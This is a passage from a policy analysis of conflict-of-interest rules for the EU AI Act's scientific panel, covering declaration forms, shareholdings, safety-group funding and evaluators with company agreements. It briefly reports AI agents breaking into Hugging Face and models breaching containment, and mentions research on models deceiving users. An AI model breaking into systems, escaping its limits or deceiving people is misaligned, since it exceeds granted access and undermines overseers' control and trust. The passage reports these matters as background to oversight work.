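The former employee's case is harder to decide than the table suggests. Owning shares in a company is not usually thought of as having a contract with it, but stock options, shares that the company will hand over later, and instalments of severance pay all rest on an agreement. Most people who leave an AI company also remain bound by a confidentiality agreement, which is a contract. Read literally, the call would bar them for as long as that agreement lasted, which might be for life. Under the regulation, an official could consider what the agreement requires.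 A promise never to criticise the company would directly affect a person's judgement, while a promise to protect trade secrets need not, although it limits what the person can tell the panel.

Whether the ban covers a university research grant depends on who signed the agreement. The ban concerns contracts of "the expert", and a company that funds research usually contracts with the university. The ban can therefore exclude a professor who gives Google one day of paid advice a year under a personal contract, but not a colleague whose whole group depends on Google's money, even though the colleague is more dependent on the company. The Commission knows about this kind of tie, since it asks on its form about support to the applicant's "research entity" as well as to the applicant. Experts whose employers do contract work for AI companies benefit from the same distinction.

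The eligibility of a professor at a university with an open model depends mainly on whether the university is a provider. If it is, the professor is a provider's employee, and eligibility depends on how broadly the qualifier is read. A historian who studies the social effects of AI in a different faculty from the model's developers has a good case for eligibility, while the leader of the team that built the model has a poor one, especially if the panel is to advise on whether open models pose systemic risk.

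Free computing credits usually come with terms of use. A researcher who accepts them has probably made a contract with the provider, but if the university holds the account, the researcher may have none. It would be odd for membership to depend on who holds the account. The size of the gift and whether the researcher could carry on without it are better guides. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) assumes that a focus on "contractual relationships" misses ties such as computing access, research funding and advisory board seats. Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, was commenting on similar wording in the rules for experts who evaluate models.

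A chatbot subscription is a contract with a provider, and even a free account normally requires the user to accept terms. If officials had enforced the call as written, they would have excluded nearly everyone who uses the models that the panel studies, including researchers who pay for access to test them. The regulation avoids this, because a monthly subscription could not reasonably affect anyone's independence. The declaration form has no question about subscriptions either. The absurdity of excluding so many people is good evidence that officials read the regulation's qualifier back into the call, though it does not show how they treated the computing credits.

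### The missing cooling-off period

The ban covers only current employment and contracts, so a person could leave Anthropic on a Friday and apply on Monday without breaching it. The application form asks about jobs in the past five years. A recent one may lead officials to reject the applicant or keep them off certain tasks, but no rule requires either. The Commission clearly did not want to exclude people with a company background. Its announcement of the members, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, mentions their experience in "frontier AI" and "industry".

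The first selection created a short, unintended cooling-off period. The ban applied on the day of application, and the Commission took eight and a half months to announce the members, so anyone who left an AI provider to apply had been out for at least that long by then, unless they went back in the meantime. A faster selection would shorten this gap, as would replacing a member through a new call during the term.

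The Commission looks further back when it hires experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, applies the same Article 68(2)(b). It also requires officials to consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management, staff or resources. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. Providers can object to the expert chosen for their model, a right the panel's regulation does not give them.

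Panel members can receive these evaluation jobs directly, without answering a separate call. Someone who left a provider three months ago would have to declare that job when applying to the panel, but officials could still appoint them and let them vote on an alert about the provider's model. The Commission evidently accepts that independence can depend on a person's recent past, but only the rules for evaluators require officials to consider recent contracts when judging it.

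Without a waiting period, a panel member who recently worked as an engineer for an AI provider might have to say whether a model they helped to train, and which is still on sale, poses a systemic risk. They would then be judging their own work and that of former colleagues. After a year away, they would not have built most of the models that come before the panel. A waiting period also makes it harder for a company to place someone on the panel with an unwritten understanding that they can return to their old job afterwards. And because the Commission's definition of a conflict of interest includes what others may reasonably perceive, a very recent job can be a problem even if the person's advice is impeccable.

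A waiting period, however, would keep people out until much of their useful knowledge was out of date. Candidates would also have to find other work in the meantime, outside the companies that employ so many people with their skills. The ban on current ties already excludes anyone unwilling to leave a provider, and a waiting period would burden those who have left. Officials can more precisely address conflicts of interest by keeping a former OpenAI employee off tasks about OpenAI while still using that person's knowledge on everything else.

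Uuk tried to reconcile these arguments for evaluators. He noted that the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, but accepted that AI is a smaller and newer field. He proposed letting people come straight from providers until 2 August 2028. From then on, a tie to any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert if it created a conflict of interest. For the two years before that, officials would consider only ties to the company whose model was under evaluation, and these would not necessarily disqualify the expert. The Commission did not adopt this timetable, but its final rules require evaluators to declare their interests, a requirement Uuk had found missing from the draft.

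His plan fits the panel fairly well, but it assumes that by 2028 there will be enough independent experts for the panel to adopt the stricter rule. If companies keep building nearly all the leading models, the number of people with recent experience of that work and no recent tie to a provider may not grow much. A limit on work concerning a former employer would be safer than a general bar, because it would address the most obvious conflict without depriving the panel of much expertise.

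Uuk also wanted to bar evaluators from working for providers for the 12 months immediately after their appointment, so that nobody could write a favourable assessment in the hope of a job. This would not keep people with current knowledge off the panel, but it could put off younger researchers, who would give up a year of the best-paid jobs in their field for a part-time role that often pays nothing.

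At present, a panel member can join a provider the day after their term ends. The member must continue to protect confidential information but does not have to tell the Commission about the new job. The 2026 rules are stricter for the outside technical experts whom a company under investigation hires to read the Commission's unredacted file. If one of these experts takes a job with that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, both the expert and the company must inform the Commission.

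## What the declaration of interests asks and how it is judged

The ban covers only current jobs and contracts. Every applicant also had to list past jobs, shares, research funding and a spouse's employer on the declaration of interests, a form that the European Commission attached to its June 2025 call. Officials then decide whether any of these interests creates a conflict. Applicants can work out fairly well what they have to declare, but they have very little information for predicting the decision.

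### The eight headings

Under each heading, applicants answer "yes" or "no". They must give details of every "yes", and the Commission rejects applications that leave them out.

| Heading | What applicants must declare | Period or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment, consultancy and legal representation | Jobs, consultancy and advisory work, unpaid posts, legal representation | Past five years |
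| 2. Managing and advisory bodies | Taking part in an organisation's internal decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with a vote on its output | Past five years |
| 3. Research support | Grants, fellowships, sponsorship and non-monetary support, for the applicant or the applicant's research entity | Past five years |
| 4. Financial interests | Shares and other stock | Current holdings of more than €10,000 in one entity, or at least 5% of its votes |
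| 5. Intellectual property | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current rights |
| 6. Public statements and positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process; posts that involved representing interests or defending an opinion | Past five years for opinions and testimony; no period stated for posts |
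| 7. Close family | Relatives' interests that could be seen as undermining the applicant's independence | None |
| 8. Other information | Anything else that could be seen as undermining independence | None |

Headings 1, 2 and 3 concern organisations "with an interest in the field of activity of the scientific panel", a phrase the Commission does not define. OpenAI obviously has such an interest, but so does the AI Office. Panel members Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald helped lead the drafting of the code as unpaid chairs, a role that probably belongs under heading 1. The role does not tie them to a company, but it could matter if the panel has to advise on whether a company has kept commitments they helped write.

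Read literally, the form requires applicants to declare an unpaid post at a grant-funded non-profit but not a salaried job there. The question about paid employment covers only "legal entities", while the one about unpaid posts also covers "bodies". The form defines a legal entity as a business, industry association, consultancy, research institution or other enterprise with significant commercial funding, and bodies as governmental, international and non-profit organisations. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this omission. It also publishes members' CVs, so a salaried job at a non-profit would rarely stay hidden.

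Heading 3 is the broadest. It has no minimum amount, and non-monetary support would include free computing time and perhaps early access to a model. The Commission does not define "research entity". A professor who takes it to mean the whole university would have to find out which companies had funded any department over five years, while a colleague who takes it to mean one laboratory could answer from memory.

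Heading 6 covers less than its title suggests. A researcher must declare having testified to a parliament on behalf of a non-profit, but probably need not declare having written a newspaper article calling for a halt to the training of larger models, unless the researcher held a post that involved defending that opinion. The article could be stronger evidence about the researcher's impartiality than the testimony.

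Close family means spouse, children and parents. A registered partner counts as a spouse, and a spouse's children count as the applicant's own. Siblings and unregistered partners do not count, so an applicant who has lived with a Google engineer for ten years might have nothing to enter under heading 7. Heading 8 should cover that case. Applicants need only declare the family interests they know about, and they must tell the relatives concerned that the Commission will publish the information.

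The Commission seems to have adapted a standard form. A 2023 declaration published by the Scientific Advice Mechanism, another EU body for scientific advice, contains nearly identical definitions. Both forms define "meeting", although none of the panel's eight questions uses the word. The use of a standard form probably explains why the panel's version does not mention ties typical of AI, such as computing credits and employee stock options. The panel's version is stricter about incomplete answers, which lead to automatic rejection. The stated penalty on the 2023 form was possible exclusion from all or part of the work.

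### Shares and the 10,000-euro threshold

An applicant with €9,000 in each of three providers, or €27,000 in total, has nothing to declare under heading 4, while an applicant with €10,500 in a single provider must declare it. This makes sense for advice about one company, because the first applicant has less at stake in any one of them. But the panel also advises on questions that affect every large provider, such as how to classify models with systemic risk, and for those the total invested in the industry matters more.

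Heading 8 partly closes this gap, as does the European Commission's regulation on the panel, which requires experts to declare any interest, whatever its value, that others may reasonably see as compromising. A careful applicant would therefore mention the €27,000. But an applicant who left it out could reply in good faith that each holding was below the threshold the Commission had set.

The voting threshold can require an expert to declare a stake even when its value is low. A founder with 5 per cent of the shares and votes in a start-up worth €20,000 must declare the stake, although it is worth only €1,000.

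The Commission does not explain how to value shares in unlisted companies or whether unexercised options count, and it does not mention investment funds. Someone with €300,000 in an index fund that holds 5 per cent of its assets in one provider indirectly owns €15,000 of that company, which is above the threshold if indirect holdings count. A €9,000 holding would also exceed the threshold if the share price rose by about 11 per cent, and the panel member would then have to file a new form.

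The table for shareholdings has columns for the investment, the company and a description, but none for the value. Readers of a published declaration cannot tell whether a holding is worth €11,000 or €1 million unless the member volunteers a figure.

### How officials get from an interest to a conflict

Under the European Commission's guidance, officials decide whether a "yes" on the form reveals a conflict "relevant to the subject at hand". If it does, they must refuse the applicant or impose restrictions.

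Officials may restrict a member by keeping them out of certain meetings or activities, such as drafting opinions, or by requiring them to abstain from discussing or voting on particular items. If officials refuse an applicant because of a conflict, they must tell the applicant the outcome of the assessment. The call does not provide for a separate review of the decision.

Neither the call nor the regulation contains criteria for this judgement. Applicants cannot look up how large a shareholding must be to create a conflict rather than just a duty to declare it, how long a past job remains relevant, or whether a spouse's job counts as much as their own. Officials may have internal guidelines, but applicants could not use them to decide whether to sell shares or give up a grant before applying.

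It is reasonable to leave officials some discretion, because a rigid list would sometimes exclude a useful expert over a trivial interest. ICCL's stricter proposal would also require judgement, since the form collects interests and somebody would still have to decide which of them were conflicts. The Commission could have kept its discretion and published a few worked examples. Without them, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar applicants alike.

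### An applicant with four interests

Eva, an invented applicant, applied in September 2025. She worked as an engineer at OpenAI for four years, left in September 2022, and still owns €40,000 of its shares. Since leaving, she has lived on a foundation fellowship and studied how to test models. Her husband works at Anthropic. She has no contract with OpenAI or any other provider, so the ban does not exclude her.

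She answers "yes" under four headings:

- **Employment:** She left OpenAI three years ago, which is within the five-year period. If she had left in August 2020, she would not have had to declare the job.
- **Research support:** She must declare the fellowship, however small it is.
- **Financial interests:** Her shares are worth four times the threshold.
- **Close family:** She must declare her husband's job if it could be seen as undermining her independence, which it clearly could. The same goes for any shares he has in Anthropic.

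The old job is probably the least serious of these on its own, since OpenAI has replaced most of the models she worked on. The importance of the fellowship depends on what the foundation wants from AI policy. The shares are a more direct problem because she could lose money if the AI Office takes action against OpenAI. She could sell them and file a new form, since heading 4 covers only current investments. The guidance does not list a sale among the measures officials may take, but presumably nothing stops them from suggesting it. She has no comparable remedy for her husband's job, which provides part of the household's income.

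Officials could reasonably refuse her. They could also appoint her and keep her away from anything that concerns OpenAI or Anthropic. With that restriction, she would have missed some of the panel's most important work so far, its contribution to the European Commission's requests for information to those two companies. She could still help with other subjects, such as biological risks or the manipulation of users, but restrictions work less well there because a new test for dangerous capabilities would apply to both companies' models even if her assignment named neither. The rules would allow an official to refuse her because too little useful work was left, or to appoint her because her knowledge of a large laboratory was worth the trouble.

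If Eva had held only €9,000 in OpenAI shares and had not married her partner or registered their relationship, she would have had nothing to declare under headings 4 and 7. Her partner's job could have influenced her just as much, but she would have had to recognise that it belonged under heading 8.

### Checking what applicants declare

The system relies mainly on self-reporting. Applicants declare on their honour that the form is true and complete to the best of their knowledge, and they do not have to attach bank or tax records. According to the privacy statement attached to the European Commission's call, the AI Office also searches public information, such as publications, for potential conflicts. It can ask for further documents.

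These searches work best for interests that academics already disclose. Scientific papers often name their funders, so an official has a fair chance of finding an undeclared company grant. A private consulting fee or a shareholding usually leaves much less public trace. The checks are therefore weakest for personal financial interests, which applicants also have the most reason to hide.

An expert who fails to declare an interest can lose their seat on the panel, but the regulation does not provide for a fine. For a well-known academic, the embarrassment of a public dismissal may be the stronger deterrent, although it works only if somebody finds the omission.

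### Updates, tasks and dismissal

Members must file a new form "promptly" whenever their circumstances change, but there is no deadline in days and no yearly renewal. A member whose circumstances do not change may therefore serve the whole two-year term on one form.

The duty to update covers "upcoming activities", so a member who accepts a job at a provider while still on the panel would probably have to report it straight away, even if the job starts after the term. The Commission could then take the member off work about the future employer. The duty does not cover a member who only hopes for an offer.

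The European Commission's regulation leaves the daily management of conflicts of interest to the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The AI Office therefore helps decide who is too conflicted to give advice that it uses itself. It knows the work well enough to help judge whether an interest matters, but it also has reasons to be lenient with an expert it badly needs or strict with one whose advice is inconvenient. Neither the regulation nor the call gives an outside ethics body a role.

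The most important decision after appointment is who works on which task. The Commission appoints members to each task after consulting the panel's chair and asking the members themselves. It considers conflicts of interest alongside expertise, availability and security concerns, and a conflict does not automatically bar someone from a task. If only one member understands a particular kind of cyberattack, the Commission could appoint that person as rapporteur despite a conflict that would have ruled out someone easier to replace.

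Members who start preparing an alert on their own initiative do not go through the check that comes with an appointment, so the secretariat has to rely on its general duty to identify conflicts. A former employee of one company could begin work on an alert about a rival. Other members would still have to vote for the alert, but based on facts and reasons that the former employee had helped to select.

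The regulation requires the Commission to take a member off a task in one situation. When the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether the appointment could affect the member's ability to carry out an existing panel task independently, impartially and objectively. If the Commission concludes that it could, it must give the existing task to someone else. This rule covers a conflict between two public assignments, and the regulation has no equally firm rule for a member who owns shares in the company under discussion.

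Recusals can also make it harder to pass an alert. If ten of the 60 members had to abstain because of their interests and the threshold stayed at 31 votes, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50, or 62 per cent. Each abstention would help the provider as much as a vote against the alert, even if the member abstained because of a tie to that provider's competitor. The panel could avoid this by leaving recused members out of the total used to set the threshold, if the regulation's wording allows it.

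The rules are unclear about what should happen to a member who correctly reports a new interest. Suppose a member inherits €50,000 of Google shares halfway through the term and files a new form the same day. The member has met the duty to declare and has no job or contract with Google. In its guidance, the Commission describes refusal and restrictions only as decisions about applicants, but excluding the member from work on Google would be the obvious response. Dismissal would be harder to justify unless the holding were large enough to cast doubt on the member's independence from Google.

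### The missing rules of procedure

The panel's rules of procedure are the natural place to settle these details. The regulation requires them to put into practice the principles on independence, declarations, transparency and confidentiality. They must also cover voting, including the silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects in time. This procedure complicates recusal, because a conflicted member's silence should not count as consent.

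The panel adopts the rules by simple majority, but the AI Office, as the panel's secretariat, must propose them and agree to them. The members therefore cannot impose stricter rules on themselves if the AI Office objects.

It is unclear whether the panel has adopted rules of procedure. The Commission must publish any such rules, but neither its web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, nor its report on the panel's 23 November meeting mentions them. The web page does describe the members' declarations of confidentiality and commitment. Uuk reported that the Advisory Forum, the separate body that includes industry, adopted its own rules at its second meeting on 16 November.

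If the panel has not yet adopted rules of procedure, it helped with inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic before settling how recusal works. Officials could still have kept members with conflicts away from that work, because the secretariat's duty to manage conflicts does not depend on those rules. The Commission's report does not mention whether anyone stepped aside. If the panel has adopted rules and the Commission has not published them, outsiders cannot use them to check how the panel handles conflicts.

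### What readers of the declarations can learn

The Commission has published the biographies and declarations of all 60 members in one PDF, linked from its page on the panel. For each past job, advisory role or source of research support, members enter the organisation's name, the start and end months, and a short description on the form. Heading 3 is probably the most informative part, because most members work at universities and a company grant to a professor's laboratory belongs there. Readers can compare the entries with the member's CV and papers.

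A "no" is harder to interpret. Under heading 4, it can mean that a member owns no shares in AI companies or that every holding is below the threshold. Under heading 7, it may mean only that the member does not know what a parent has invested in.

The declaration form also has no space to record the officials' decision. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the declarations, but not its assessments of them or any restrictions that followed. If Eva were on the panel, readers could learn about her OpenAI shares but not whether officials had considered them harmless or had barred her from all work on the company. When the Future of Life Institute asked for quick publication in 2024, it argued that this would allow "external verification of independence", but outsiders can verify only part of what a member declares and can't verify how the Commission dealt with it.

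The Commission publishes forms only for the applicants it appoints, so readers cannot compare them with those it rejects. If several members had declared company grants, readers would know that such grants do not always lead to refusal, but not whether officials had rejected other applicants with similar grants, or why.

The Commission also tells search engines not to show the forms in their results. A journalist who searches for a member's name together with "Google" may never find the declaration that connects the member to the company. The measure has a reasonable purpose, because the forms can contain details about spouses, children and parents who did not apply themselves. It mostly affects people who do not know that the declarations exist, since those who know where to look can search the whole PDF at once.

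The time limit on publication may do more damage. The Commission keeps a declaration online only while the person is a member, and under the privacy statement the responsible AI Office unit keeps applicants' data only for the panel's term, which for the present members ends around June 2028. ICCL has warned that providers will successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel is not impartial. A case about advice given in 2026 could easily still be running after the declarations of the experts who gave it have been taken offline.

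## Experts from safety groups funded by grants or working with AI companies

Many of the people who test advanced models from outside the companies that build them work at safety groups, which are non-profit or independent organisations that study, test or campaign on risks from advanced AI. The ban on ties to providers usually doesn't exclude their staff, so the declaration of interests is the main check on them. People still question their independence because the groups get most of their funding from grants by a few wealthy donors, and some test models under agreements with the companies that the AI Office supervises.

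### Who pays for safety groups

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders. Manifund, a small grant-making platform, updated it on 1 November. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates, and those for 2026 are mostly plans.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
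| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave about 72 per cent of the 2025 total. Its share falls to 54 per cent in the plans for 2026 because the other funders expect to increase their giving faster. The real share may be lower still, since Coefficient has set aside the $1 billion for catastrophic risks in general, not only those involving AI.

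The money is more concentrated than the table shows, because some donors give through several funders. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round for 2026, and helps finance Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. BlueDot Impact, another smaller funder, received $25.6 million from Coefficient.

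Coefficient is slowly becoming less dependent on the couple. Tuna said in a conversation on the website of Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. That is roughly a fifth of what it gave to all causes. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay from the effective altruism movement (which seeks to make donations do the most good), compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. But it says AI safety funding is arguably diverse.

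*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave Redwood Research, a young organisation, a $36 million grant in November 2025, and that Redwood was one of two organisations OpenAI called in after OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He said that governments' own AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that the people whom philanthropy trains "could then get hired by the regulators down the line". The Commission gains from this training, but it also means that one foundation has helped to decide which experts are available.

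### Funders with stakes in AI companies

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026. His stake is worth billions, according to a *New York Times* article from that day, quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. If the non-profit funds safety groups, the money available for them will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

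Coefficient evidently considers such holdings a problem. On 22 October 2026 it announced that by default neither it nor Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, keeps its stakes in AI companies. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work it funds. Manifund describes the policy as covering investments by the two organisations, and it is unclear whether it also covers the couple's older stake in Anthropic.

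Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021 and named Jaan Tallinn, the founding donor of SFF, as lead investor. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. The donors behind four of Manifund's 13 funders therefore invested in that round, though this does not show what they own today.

The OpenAI Foundation is closer to a provider than any of these. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. Manifund estimates that it will be the second-largest funder of AI safety in 2026, but by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Anthropic plans a fund with 5 per cent of its shares, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. It intends to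 keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other giving, but the fund will be able to make large donations to non-profits. Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded from such figures that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That is probably true of total funding, but it matters less for a particular piece of advice. If a Commission fine cut Anthropic's share price by 2 per cent, donors who held only Anthropic shares would have 2 per cent less to give, and few grantees would notice.

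A grantee would notice if a donor took offence. A group that hopes for money from Anthropic's employees has a reason to criticise Anthropic less, and perhaps to criticise OpenAI more. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Berger insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It still expects to give about $100 million this year, so a funder can evidently operate on a large scale without these donors.

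### How the panel's rules treat a grant

The ban does not exclude a researcher whose entire income is a Coefficient fellowship, because a foundation that sells no AI models is not a provider. The researcher only has to declare the fellowship, and officials then decide whether it creates a conflict of interest.

Members need not state on the declaration form how much a grant was worth, so a member who received a few hundred euros for travel and one whose whole team depends on a single donor may make nearly identical entries. They also need not state where the funder got the money. A researcher with a grant from Lightcone Commons would name it on the form, but might be unable to identify two of the donors on its first, tentative list because they were anonymous.

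Company money can also reach a researcher through a public body. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A member who received a grant from the fund could reasonably declare it as support from the institute, and the entry would not show that AI providers had contributed.

Grants from the new company-linked foundations are harder to classify. The OpenAI Foundation controls a provider but is a separate organisation, so a literal reading of the ban does not cover a researcher's contract with it for a personal grant. Anthropic's fund will be a separate company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its grants are hard to classify for the same reason.

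Officials could refuse such an applicant anyway, because the ban is only a minimum. But it would be simpler to treat a provider's parent and subsidiaries as part of the provider. The Commission already has to consider shared ownership when it hires experts to evaluate a model.

The chairs of the code faced a wider test than the panel does, and it could have covered an employer's dependence on a donor. Daniel Privitera ran the KIRA Center while he was a vice-chair. The Berlin-based Global Technology Risk Foundation lists the center as a grantee since 2023, along with the evaluation group Apollo Research. Under the panel's rule, the same grant only has to be declared and judged.

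### Whether grants bias the advice

Donors can influence expert advice by choosing which researchers to fund, even when those researchers are sincere. A donor who believes that advanced AI could kill millions of people will tend to fund researchers who take that possibility seriously. Researchers who consider the danger exaggerated find it harder to get money, so fewer of them build the careers that the Commission looks for.

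Some donors also have definite views on regulation. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits for AI development, certification of data centres and off-switches. An expert who concludes that speed limits are pointless has some reason not to say so if their group depends on SFF funding. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbies on the AI Act and commented on the panel's rules in 2024, gave $7 million in grants in 2025.

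There is little direct evidence that donors punish disagreement. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher over public statements that it called "contrary to the values of SFF". Nothing in Manifund's account indicates that the statements concerned a finding about AI risk, but the case shows that a grant can depend on what the recipient says outside the funded work.

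Safety groups have a professional interest as well. If the panel decided that most risks from AI were small, donors would have less reason to pay for research on them. The field is also small enough for personal relationships to matter. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and FAR.AI, two research groups with links to panel members, are among nine organisations that SFF's managers invited to comment on disputed grants. They have no vote, but their comments could affect other groups' chances of funding.

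Defenders of these experts reply that donors do not sell models. A foundation earns nothing when the AI Office is lenient with a provider, and it gains no customers when the Office is strict with a competitor. This is a good answer for donors with no stake in AI companies, but a weaker one for donors who own shares. Moskovitz's public position is some evidence against the suspicion that he wanted to raise the value of his shares. On the day Anthropic went public, he told the *New York Times* that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". This evidence is weaker, however, because he no longer owned the shares by then.

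They also point out that every expert is paid by someone. Professors depend on ministries, companies and research councils, and many European AI researchers have grants from the Commission itself, which gives them a reason not to annoy it. Influence can also come without money. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the UN climate panel's most serious independence problem is that governments approve its summary line by line.

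All experts have interests, but these are more worrying when many experts share them. If 20 professors depend on 20 different governments, their biases will partly cancel out, whereas ten safety researchers with the same donor are more likely to lean the same way. The Commission could check for this by counting how many members name the same funder in the declarations it already has. If the number is high, the Commission could pair a rapporteur from a safety group with a contributor who has a different funder.

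In its 2024 letter, ICCL focused more on company money, and accused AI providers of setting up think tanks and capturing academia. This description fits a foundation that owns part of a provider fairly well, but not one that wants providers to slow down, although that foundation may also hope to influence the regulator.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has faced questions about conflicts of interest. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Policy Press complained more generally that the panel named its funders without giving amounts, and that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". Both points apply to the EU's declaration form.

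### Panel members from evaluation groups

At least five of the 60 members whom the European Commission lists on its website have worked for groups that test advanced models or do research on their safety:

- **METR**, which tests whether models have dangerous capabilities: Hjalmar Wijk is its chief scientist, according to METR's *Hjalmar Wijk*.
- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive their users or developers: Marius Hobbhahn co-founded it, and Charlotte Stix has led its work on AI governance.
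- **FAR.AI**, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems: Adam Gleave co-founded it.
- **CAIS**, which does research and campaigns on catastrophic risks: Mantas Mazeika has been a research scientist there since 2024.

Members serve in a personal capacity, but their employers may see the appointment as advancing their own goals. When CAIS (2026) announced Mazeika's appointment, it described its mission as turning AI safety research into governance structures and wrote that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within that objective". CAIS made clear that it had an institutional interest in what the panel achieves, though it did not claim to give Mazeika instructions, which would breach the AI Act.

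### Whether an employer's contract counts

Evaluation groups often need a developer's cooperation to test models before release or see data the company keeps secret, so they sign an agreement with the company. If that agreement counted as an expert's own contract with a provider, the ban could exclude much of these groups' staff.

The wording suggests that METR's agreement with Anthropic does not exclude a scientist who works for METR, for the same reason that a company's grant to a university does not exclude a professor there. Anthropic made the agreement with METR rather than with the scientist.

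One argument for the wider reading is that the independence requirement is meant to avoid conflicts of interest, according to Recital 8 of the regulation (reproduced in Springlex, 2025), and an employer's contract can create one. On a strictly literal reading, a consultant who advises Google could escape the ban by registering a company with no other staff and working through it, which cannot be what the Commission intended. Officials should treat that company's contract as the consultant's own. The link between expert and contract is weaker for one scientist among many in an organisation with several sources of income, and stronger for its chief executive, who negotiates the agreement and is responsible for the budget.

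Staff may also have personal agreements with the provider. A company that lets outsiders see its unreleased models will usually want each of them to sign a confidentiality agreement, which raises the same problem as former employees' agreements. Officials would again have to look at what the person had promised, because a promise to let the company approve any criticism would affect an evaluator's independence.

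The best reading is that an employer's contract does not normally trigger the ban, but the expert should declare it and the Commission should consider it when assigning tasks. The form makes declaring it harder than it should be. Free access to a model for research fits under research support. A fee for testing a model is not really research support, and it goes to the employer rather than the expert, so the expert would probably have to mention it under "other information".

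### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

The question became urgent within a few months of the panel's appointment. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

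Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because a bank examiner works for the supervisor and has legal powers, while METR's staff are there only with Anthropic's agreement. METR therefore has more to lose than an examiner if the company becomes unhappy with the arrangement, even if Anthropic doesn't pay it.

In the same weeks, panel members contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to both companies, as the European Commission reported on 25 November. By then METR had agreements with both companies, and Apollo had one with OpenAI.

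Evaluators working inside a company may already know part of the answer when the AI Office asks for every case in which a model breached containment. A colleague of theirs who sits on the panel may have heard something that their employer's agreement forbids passing on. Panel members must also keep the panel's draft questions confidential, and those questions would interest the companies. Keeping the two sets of confidential information separate takes some discipline in a small organisation.

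Contributing a question is fairly harmless. A member who wanted to protect OpenAI could leave out an awkward question, but another member could add it, and the AI Office decides what to send. The conflict is more serious when members assess the answers. If OpenAI cites tests by METR or Apollo to show that its new safety practices work, a panel member who works for the group cited would be judging their own employer's work.

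No recusals have been made public, and the Commission's account does not name the members who contributed. Members with ties to the two companies may have stayed out of the work, or they may equally have written some of the best questions. The Commission could have made clear which happened by adding one sentence on how it handled those ties.

The declarations may not help either, because they may be out of date. A new agreement between a member's employer and a provider is a change of circumstances, and the member should file a new form if it might affect their independence or appear to. The Commission last updated its page on the panel on 5 November, after Anthropic's announcement but before OpenAI's later that month. Unless the Commission has replaced the file without changing that date, the published declarations cannot reflect the OpenAI agreement.

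Excluding these members from the subject altogether would be a mistake, because people who have watched models escape their limits know which records to ask for, and the AI Office needs that knowledge. It would be more sensible to let them suggest questions, with their employers' agreements with AI companies on record, but not assess the answers of any company their employer works with.

### Scoring evaluators instead of barring them

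The AI Office is working on a more finely graded approach to the closely related problem of how far to trust an external evaluator's findings when the evaluator has worked with the model's provider. Providers must evaluate their models with systemic risk, and the code gives external evaluators a part in this.

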